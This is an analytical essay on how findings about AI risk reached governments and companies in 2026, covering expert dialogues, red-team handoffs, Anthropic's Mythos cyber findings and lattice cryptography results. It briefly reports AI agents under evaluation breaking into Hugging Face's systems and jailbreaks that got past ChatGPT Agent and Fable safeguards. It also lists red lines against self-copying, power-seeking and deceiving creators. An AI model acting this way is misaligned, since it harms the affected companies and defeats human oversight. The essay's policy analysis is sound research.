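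Critics object to both the panel's language and its independence. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes the panel's definition of AI for leaving out the people who build the systems, which could lead to policies that fail to hold them responsible. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links give governments an easy reason to ignore findings they dislike, even though the links do not show that the findings are wrong.

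The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can respond faster than an annual report allows. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The brief reviews practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting, and does not predict a severe loss of control.

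Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a requirement that companies prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training or deploying it. These proposals go much further than either of his reports, and they gave governments something specific to accept or reject. But he now has to persuade governments that his reports are neutral while he campaigns for particular laws. The government with the most power over the leading companies had also already voted against the panel.

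## Structured dialogues and exercises

A structured dialogue is a planned series of meetings or rounds of questions with set participants, rules and an intended output. A government that votes against a UN panel may still let its experts join a dialogue with experts from a rival country. Participants who doubt a finding can challenge it and get an answer the same day, whereas a reader who doubts a report usually stops reading. Participants who accept a statement in front of their rivals will find it awkward to disown later. They also report the finding to officials at home who know them and might never open a foreign report. But a dialogue involves only a few dozen people, so its influence depends on whom they can reach afterwards.

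### American and Chinese experts

Track 1 talks are between governments, and Track 2 talks are between people outside government. Track 1.5 talks mix the two, as China-US Focus explains. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 series on AI and national security in October 2019. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025, when several members described their work at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, led the American team. Two private foundations paid for the talks.

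The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought the most valuable memos were about how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China doesn't know how AI weapons can go wrong, they will expect China to deploy them carelessly and may cut corners themselves to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the failures accurately weakens the case for cutting corners. It is also more convincing than an American report on Chinese thinking, because the Americans can question the people who wrote it.

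The experts found that they used the same words differently, so they compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published. They did not try to negotiate shared ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the glossary as a modest contribution, but one likely to survive political disruption because it is useful to both countries.

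### Credit for the nuclear statement

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl noted that the Track 2 teams had already agreed on this. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The order of events gives little support to Forrest's stronger claim.

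| Date | Governments | Unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | | Brookings and Tsinghua hold their first round |
| 2022 | The United States commits itself to human control of nuclear decisions | |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI | |
| Early 2024 | | The two teams report that they agree on human control |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | A separate group of experts meets in Thailand |
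| August 2024 | | The glossary comes out |
| September 2024 | China does not sign a declaration with similar wording in Seoul | |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi issue their statement | |

The American government did not need persuading in 2024. It had already made its own commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced in a speech that the White House would seek a global accord on the subject, Deccan Herald reported. If the unofficial talks changed anyone's mind, it was probably someone on the Chinese side.

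China's behaviour in Seoul suggests that the glossary was not enough. Only weeks after the glossary appeared, China declined to sign the Seoul declaration, which was not legally binding (Fortune, 2024) and called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026) says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the presidents' statement took more than a year to negotiate. He recalls that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, and that bilateral talks on the subject would open a gap between Russia and China. Academics could do little about that. Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but says there is no substitute for governments talking directly.

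Still, the experts had agreed on the principle before their governments held their first official talks on AI, and they had kept quiet partly to make such talks easier. Chinese officials who wondered whether the Americans meant what they said could have asked the Tsinghua team, which had spent years questioning them. This would be conceptual use, and it is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the wording because the American policy, the Seoul declaration and the experts' own formula are so similar. A second unofficial series, whose members had close government ties, was under way in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), so even if unofficial talks helped, it is hard to say which ones.

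Confidentiality helps people speak freely in dialogues, but it makes the dialogues' influence harder to prove. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the think tank IAPS, recommends keeping secret who said what. It also suggests that organisers consider hiding who attended, but warns that this can make a dialogue less credible. The best evidence of influence would probably be a Chinese official's account of how Beijing decided, or a dated memo from the Tsinghua team to the foreign ministry.

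The statement was also a fairly easy case. Few people would argue for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the United States conceded nothing new. Even so, the statement came five years after the first Brookings-Tsinghua round. After Geneva, the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a new official dialogue.

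### Scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety mainly involve scientists, and participants sign a statement at the end of each meeting. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in Oxford in October 2023. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

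At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power and deceiving their creators. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Most reports reach decision-makers much less directly, but the officials' enthusiasm doesn't mean they will act on the proposal.

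In Venice, the scientists called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, under which national safety authorities would commit to measures such as registering models. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) includes Zhang's claim that governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements. Zhang helped found the series, so a government document that drew on one of the statements would be better evidence.

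The Shanghai meeting took place in July 2025 alongside the World AI Conference, China's main gathering on the technology. *Special Edition*, a newsletter, reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference about losing control of AI that improves itself. Chinese scientists can evidently reach the country's top leaders, and the dialogues give foreign scientists a chance to influence what some of them tell those leaders.

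The London statement of April 2026 makes the most specific requests. The scientists warned that people with very limited resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger pre-release testing and could delay release, and to put these thresholds into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for trusted defenders to have early access to powerful models so that they could fix vulnerabilities. They gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination.

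A ministry could turn several of these requests into draft rules, which is more than most scientific statements allow. But the statement is addressed to "states" and "leading AI jurisdictions", so no particular office has to answer it. Trump and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks about four weeks after the London meeting. The timing is consistent with the statement having influenced them, but four weeks is a short time for a scientists' statement to change the agenda of a presidential summit.

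Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* cites the precedent of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and credits the conferences with influencing arms-control treaties. The comparison is encouraging, but here too the influence is hard to prove, because governments also had their own reasons to sign those treaties.

### Playing through a crisis

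In a tabletop exercise, players take roles in an invented crisis and decide what to do as it unfolds. Unlike an official reading a foresight scenario, each player has to commit to a choice and then deal with the other players' response.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams used such games to get past prepared positions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, began with simple hypothetical cases. The two teams took turns writing scenarios about the accidental use of AI-enabled weapons, disinformation, and AI's connection with nuclear weapons. When the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. In one game they had to handle an escalation caused by an AI mistake in a conventional war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, which kept players from simply defending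 their own country.

Schneider found that the games also showed where the two sides disagreed or misread each other. The scenarios each side chose to write showed which dangers worried it most. Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese players, said the games had helped him see how AI could give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainty that leads to escalation. He concluded that countries should restrain their development of military AI.

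These are participants' own impressions, given at their hosts' event. To measure any change, an organiser could privately ask each player, before the game and again a month later, under what circumstances they would contact the other side or switch off an AI system. If the players are officials, the organiser could also compare their ministry's crisis plan before and after the game, as with a foresight stress test.

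The players in these games were experts outside government, so the games are only indirect evidence about exercises for officials or company staff. An official responsible for a crisis plan, or a company manager who can take a model offline, could act on a lesson immediately. But they might play less honestly, because their choices could reveal how their government or company would behave in a real crisis.

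### Questionnaires instead of meetings

Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymous questionnaires in several rounds, without having to meet. Between rounds, the organisers show them how the group answered so that they can reconsider. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one. Organisers use the classic version to seek consensus and a Policy Delphi to bring out disagreements over what governments should do.

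*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) used a Policy Delphi to study European AI governance. Of the 203 experts invited in April 2024, 29 took part. The first round had 18 questions and 22 respondents. The second had 12 questions, mostly about specific policies, and 19 respondents, 12 of whom had also answered the first. Each round included five officials from the European Commission or Parliament. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

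In the first round, 81% of the experts thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86% wanted strong global governance by the end of the decade, only about a quarter thought it likely. The experts also wanted more citizen participation than they expected. Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability.

The panel disagreed about where the EU should intervene. In the second round, 58% wanted it to regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, while 21% were opposed. Ojanen and colleagues counted this as no consensus because their lowest threshold was 60%, but with 19 respondents, one more vote in favour would have met it. The experts also disagreed about whether other countries would copy the EU's rules and whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of frontier AI. In the first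 round, about a third thought the AI Act's risk-based approach would hold up as models improved, about a quarter thought it wouldn't, and the rest were neutral.

Panelists agreed more about enforcement. In the second round, 84% considered it important to give the authorities enough resources, while 61% considered a technology-neutral definition of AI important. Continued reliance on industry self-regulation was rejected by 80%, which is unsurprising because the panel included almost nobody from industry.

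Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the method can show policymakers where experts disagree, and whether a measure lacks political will or an institution able to carry it out. This is useful to an official who would otherwise hear only from whichever expert got a meeting. But their version had much less dialogue than a usual Delphi. Participants saw only general findings from the first round and did not revise their answers, partly because some people joined only in the second round. It was closer to two linked surveys, and nobody had to defend a view or make a commitment.

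Ojanen and colleagues report no decision that followed from the study, and EU policy has moved away from the panel's main priority. In 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify EU digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the package could take away some of the tools needed to enforce the AI Act. The Omnibus changes to the Act came into force in July 2026.

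### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, more than 100 people met in Singapore to update the list of AI safety research priorities that scientists had agreed on the year before. They came from 13 countries and included academics, AI company employees and staff of government safety institutes. Before the meeting, the organisers sent out a draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report. They revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments, and kept the points that had broad support.

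The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers how to assess AI's risks, build safer systems and control them after release. It adds a section on making society more resilient, because misuse had grown so much that prevention alone was clearly not working. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires. To help rivals cooperate, the contributors identify research that gives nobody much competitive advantage, and compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

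The contributors also say that a lack of research may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI's risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. For example, the contributors consider the science fairly mature for AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people, and say that developers mainly need to agree on standards and adopt them.

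This is good evidence that incentives are often the obstacle. Most of the contributors work on AI safety, so they had reason to say that the answer was more research, and they do ask for more of it. But they left research on AI policy outside the document's scope, so they could identify the obstacle without proposing much to remove it. Their clearest request to governments is for rules requiring developers to disclose and report more, since researchers need that information. A government could show that the Consensus had influenced it by changing what its research agency funds, or by passing such a reporting rule and citing the document.

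### When the public sends comments

Public consultations are open to far more people than structured dialogues but usually involve much less discussion. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for comments on AI. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, Colombia 73 on a plan for adopting AI ethically, and the United States 326 on whether developers should release their models' weights for anyone to download. Well under 1% of the population took part in each country, with about one submission per million people in the United States.

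Officials rarely answered the people who commented, and this matters more than how few responded. Hardly anyone has time to comment on a technical paper, but even a few hundred good submissions could improve a policy. Aaronson and Moreno found that officials were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop". Commenters could not tell whether anyone had considered their submissions, and had no chance to reply to an objection.

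Aaronson and Moreno say that the few who respond to consultations tend to be policy insiders. Colombia fits this pattern, since academics sent 58% of the submissions and only one came from someone classed as an individual. The United States fits it less well, since individuals sent 74%. Australia did more to create a real exchange, holding roundtables and an online town hall that together drew 549 participants. But it did not say who they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether these events reached anyone new.

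### The already persuaded

Dialogues avoid the problem of unanswered comments partly by choosing who attends, so critics can object that they gather people who already agree. Even if organisers invite everyone fairly, they can produce a misleading consensus when one side is more likely to accept. Suppose they invite 100 experts to a dialogue on AI safety, 30 of whom fear an AI catastrophe. If half of those 30 accept but only 10% of the other 70 do, the meeting has 15 worried experts and 7 unworried ones. A view held by 30% of the experts then has the support of 68% of the room.

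Overlapping membership between the dialogues makes this worse. All four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety were on the committee that steered the Singapore Consensus, and so was Meserole, who helped start the Brookings talks. When two of these groups give the same warning, the warnings are not fully independent, as with the two reports that Bengio leads. China-US Focus also complains that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals. Such groups may agree easily because they share a profession, and miss problems that an engineer would notice.

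The organisers of the US-China talks say in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, has sustained the talks. The participants disagree about AI. At the January 2025 event, for instance, Lu said he did not believe that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, while Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said that some Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming. The participants had still all been persuaded that talking was worthwhile, which is a much weaker condition than agreeing about the danger.

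In a Brookings podcast (2026), Edelman, a participant who has worked in government, answered doubts that outsiders can contribute by saying that unofficial talks let people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". This is a good reason to hold such talks. Participants only need to understand their own government's position and be able to reach someone who can change it; they don't have to represent expert opinion.

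The objection is therefore much stronger against a signed scientific consensus than against a private negotiation. A statement that "experts agree" is persuasive only if the experts who stayed away would have agreed too. Organisers could help readers judge this by publishing how many people declined to attend or sign, and why.

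## Findings from model tests handed to governments in 2026

An engineer who doubts a test result can run the test again, whereas a signed consensus persuades only people who trust the signatories. In a red-team handoff, such results about a model's dangers or weaknesses are passed to people who can fix or prepare for them. Red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find flaws before real attackers do. A handoff works best when the finding is specific, somebody owns the thing that needs fixing, and there is a deadline, such as a model's release date. By long-standing convention in the software industry, whoever finds a flaw waits about 90 days before publishing it, which gives the owner a deadline for writing a repair, or "patch".

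### From government testers to developers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test models that companies volunteer. A developer gives the testers access to a model, sometimes including versions and safeguards that customers never see. The testers look for ways around the protections and report them to the developer, which then makes changes and may send back a new version for another round. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping governments understand AI's risks as a second purpose of the work.

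OpenAI says that CAISI found an attack that got past the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out online tasks for its user, about half the time. CAISI reported the flaw immediately, and OpenAI fixed it by the next working day. Both institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards over several rounds. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the findings led Anthropic to change the design of the filters that block dangerous requests, as well as individual rules.

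These cases are better evidence of influence than most, because a company can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The evidence comes from the companies, but they have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. A quick fix, however, blocks only one way around a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The British institute found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, Computer Weekly reported. The procedure also serves invited testers, while other people who find a jailbreak often have no means of telling the developer, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

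### What Anthropic found, and whom it told

Findings about Claude Mythos Preview were harder to hand over because the danger lay in the model's ability to find new flaws, which patching existing ones would not remove. In early 2026 Anthropic used the new model to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old, in an operating system with a reputation for security. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), Anthropic said that engineers with no security training set the model to work overnight and found a complete, working attack in the morning.

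On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company first needed better safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Instead, Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before other companies had similar models. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and promised a public report within 90 days.

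heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". The spokesperson gave no date, but by 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If Anthropic counts that use as external release, officials probably knew about the capabilities by the middle of March. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that about a week before the announcement, Vice President J. D. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies about AI security and how to respond to cyberattacks.

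On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank already had the model. Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risk from Mythos and similar models and take precautions.

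The meeting took place on the day the public heard about Mythos, but probably weeks after the government did, so the response was slower than it looks. The meeting was also unusually easy to arrange because the bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of their lobby group, the Financial Services Forum, as OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* notes. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said much the same on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

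### A warning from an opponent

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and that week an appeals court declined to suspend the label. Cyber Daily reported that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had written about how crazy such warnings sound to officials, confirmed that the company had briefed the administration while it was suing the Pentagon.

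Officials seem to have dealt with this by keeping the two matters apart. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), some key officials regarded Anthropic's leaders as "woke doomsters", but some of them also thought its tools were the best available for national security. Ten days after the bank meeting, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both sides tried beforehand to keep the Pentagon dispute separate. The bankers also heard the warning from Bessent and Powell rather than from Anthropic. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the whole financial system and had nothing to do with the dispute.

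Officials had good reason to suspect hype, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. But this claim was unusually easy to check, because partners could look at the flaws in their own code. By late May, outside security firms had reviewed most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91% of those reviewed were real, and 62% were serious. These figures came too late for the April meeting, but several flaws already had patches by then, which was evidence that they were real.

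### What people did with the warning

The banks declined to comment, so what they changed is unclear. Bloomberg's sources said that the government had asked them to search their systems with Mythos, and that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access. Canada's central bank and finance ministry met the country's banks three days after the Washington meeting, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Semafor reported that within a week the Treasury also wanted the model, to look for its own vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model and told organisations to get the basics of cybersecurity right and consider using AI for defence.

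The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect American banks, power plants and other critical services. According to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic said it had briefed CISA, but the agency still did not have the model two weeks after the announcement. Without it, CISA's staff lacked the means to act on the finding.

The best figures are for the Glasswing partners. In its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks released more than five times its usual number of patches.

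Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%), partly because many of the 90-day deadlines were still some way off. But patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. Companies using another Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws of all kinds in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Glasswing's budget was better suited to finding flaws than to fixing them. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits, which help people find flaws and perhaps draft repairs, but only $4 million in donations to open-source groups, which were short of people.

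On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government.

Government policy moved more slowly than the warning had. Bessent wanted an executive order on advanced AI, but on 21 May the White House delayed it again. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report that Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow pace and had clashed with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over it. An order was in place by 26 June. It came between six and twelve weeks after the bank meeting, set up a voluntary review of advanced models, and gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber threats.

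Yet in June the government took only days to make its most drastic decision about a model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable, the consumer version of Mythos. He also said he was worried about every company's frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls four days after Fable's launch, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models. The American government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Two weeks later the department told Anthropic it would relax the controls. On the same day, according to Kahn (2026), OpenAI said it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

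### The missing minutes

Bessent and Powell, the two most senior financial officials in the country, warned five bank chiefs, and nobody published a record of the warning. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that this leaves the banks in a bad legal position. If hackers later break into one of them, shareholders may say that its board ignored a red flag or failed to tell investors about a known risk. The bank would then have no official document to show what Bessent and Powell had told it or asked it to do.

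Shah wants regulators to set rules in advance on what sort of finding justifies a meeting and which institutions must attend. Under these rules, attendees would receive a written summary and have to pass it to their board's risk committee and record their response. Large energy and healthcare organisations would be invited as well as banks.

Regulators have reasons to prefer a conversation to a written record. Courts can order the release of written records, and a record of one meeting may limit what an agency can do at the next. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers are writing their own versions anyway, and regulators can't correct those. This seems right, especially since the proposal would keep the summary confidential.

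The case for keeping the flaws themselves secret is much stronger. An attacker can use a description of an unpatched flaw straight away, while the defender still has to write, test and install a patch. Fewer than 1% of the flaws had patches when Anthropic announced the model. This is a reason to hide technical details, most of which the bankers probably didn't need, but it doesn't justify hiding what officials asked the banks to do.

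The complaint about favouritism applies less to the meeting than to access to the model. A small bank that missed the meeting could still learn of the danger from Anthropic's public announcement that day, but it could not use Mythos to search its own systems, as JPMorgan could.

### The lattice results

Later in the year Anthropic handed over findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. If anyone builds a large quantum computer, it could break much of the encryption in use today. NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" standards that should resist such a machine. Several rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

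The first result was an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that was a candidate to become a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced on 28 July that researchers using Mythos Preview had found the attack, which significantly weakened the scheme. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours later, but its designers had had weeks to check the mathematics because Anthropic had given them the attack in June.

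Anthropic sent its larger results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, on 16 November, and Anthropic and the panel both published on 30 November. The main result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the algorithm was important in theory but did not threaten NIST's standards in practice.

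The result is about how the number of steps in an attack grows with n, the size of a lattice problem. If an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. An attack like Anthropic's takes about n^(c log n) steps, or 2^(c(log n)^2), where c is a constant and logarithms are to base 2. The same doubling of n then raises the exponent from 64c to 81c, only about 27%. A designer who made n larger for safety would get much less protection than expected.

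NIST's standards, however, keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more components of that size. At that size, the attack is infeasible. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, and older attacks require less computation. Ryan (2026) explained to worried engineers in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results did not break the standards.

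The panel expected improvements to the attack soon, but did not know whether they would ever make it practical. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and building systems that can switch schemes quickly. It also urged NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

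So the agency looked at an alarming result and decided not to change its standards, which was probably the right decision.

### Weaknesses that officials would not name

Many people confused the lattice papers with a second set of findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office said in a statement published by the NSA that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods.

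As a remedy, the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, and to find and remove several unapproved methods. Systems that could not change yet could use larger versions of older algorithms as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The post-quantum standards already existed, and President Trump had signed an order in June that set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the operators also faced an older deadline of 1 January. Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

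Anthropic paused its AI work on cryptography in October at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). If the new weaknesses were the reason, the government had known about them for a month or two before it issued this public warning.

Secrecy is less harmful when a remedy is ready, because a bank can replace its old encryption without knowing which algorithm is weak. But the bank still needs to know which systems to replace first and how much disruption to accept. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that official silence left people to rely on rumours, and that a panicked upgrade will cost more and may bring down important systems. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement.

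The NSA is reportedly considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive research and a first look at any important finding. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian doubts that the rules can work, since foreign companies would continue the same research. A first look would guarantee that findings reach the NSA, but not that they reach the people who have to repair the systems. The NSA also breaks codes, so it might sometimes prefer to leave a weakness unrepaired.

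### What made the difference

| Finding | Who could act | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | It fixed the weakness | One business day |
| Jailbreak of Fable | Commerce Department | It imposed export controls | Within four days of launch |
| Lattice attack | NIST | It kept its standards | Three days after publication |
| Mythos's hacking ability | Treasury and Federal Reserve | They warned the banks | Probably several weeks after the first briefing |
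| Weaknesses in current cryptography | NSA | It urged a faster upgrade | Probably one to two months |
| Mythos's hacking ability | White House | It ordered a voluntary review | Six to twelve weeks after the bank meeting |

The authority to act best explains the pattern. OpenAI could change its own product, the Commerce Department already had export controls, and Bessent could call a meeting without asking anyone. The executive order needed agreement between offices competing for the job, and it was the slowest decision in the table even though Bessent was pushing for it.

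Specific findings mattered more for repairs than for warnings, because people can only patch flaws they know about. None of the examples Anthropic published in April was specifically about a financial institution, and Sullivan & Cromwell, which advised companies to patch faster and check their suppliers, admitted that none of its advice was new. Having a remedy ready helped most with cryptography, where officials could tell people exactly what to install.

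But fear of cyberattack was already high. In an EY survey published in March 2026, 96% of senior security leaders called AI-enabled attacks a significant threat. Banks had worried for years about Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that moved more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and had been working with the Treasury on alternatives in case it failed. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that warnings from financial institutions led Bessent to take a bigger part in AI policy. Bessent was already receptive when he heard Anthropic's finding.

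Fear may well be why officials listened to these findings at all, but it can't explain why the same officials, in the same months, acted on some within days and on others only after weeks of argument. Every finding in the table is about computer security, so they don't show how quickly officials would act on an equally solid result about a danger they feared less. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's institute also tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or manipulate people. Those findings would make a better test.

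The export controls are the best evidence that fear can prompt government action. The government had no fix to offer, and AI Frontiers describes the jailbreak as narrow and only alleged. Even so, an official's fear and an available legal power were enough to remove the model for all its users.

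## Risk findings and decisions inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic need no legal power to hold back their own models. The staff who find a danger work for the executives who can stop a training run, so the reporting line is short. But those executives also have to bring in revenue and keep up with rivals, and a delay makes both harder. Companies try to manage this conflict with safety frameworks, which set out in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

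### How a framework is supposed to work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. The company does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. Crossing a threshold therefore requires the company to do more work before going on, but doesn't end the project.

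Staff then have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, describes how they do this. The top tier for cyberattacks includes models that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Staff run automated tests and then weigh other evidence, such as expert red-teaming. They treat test scores as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later get more out of it. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. Applying safeguards when in doubt is one answer to the evidence dilemma, but the final decision is still what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment".

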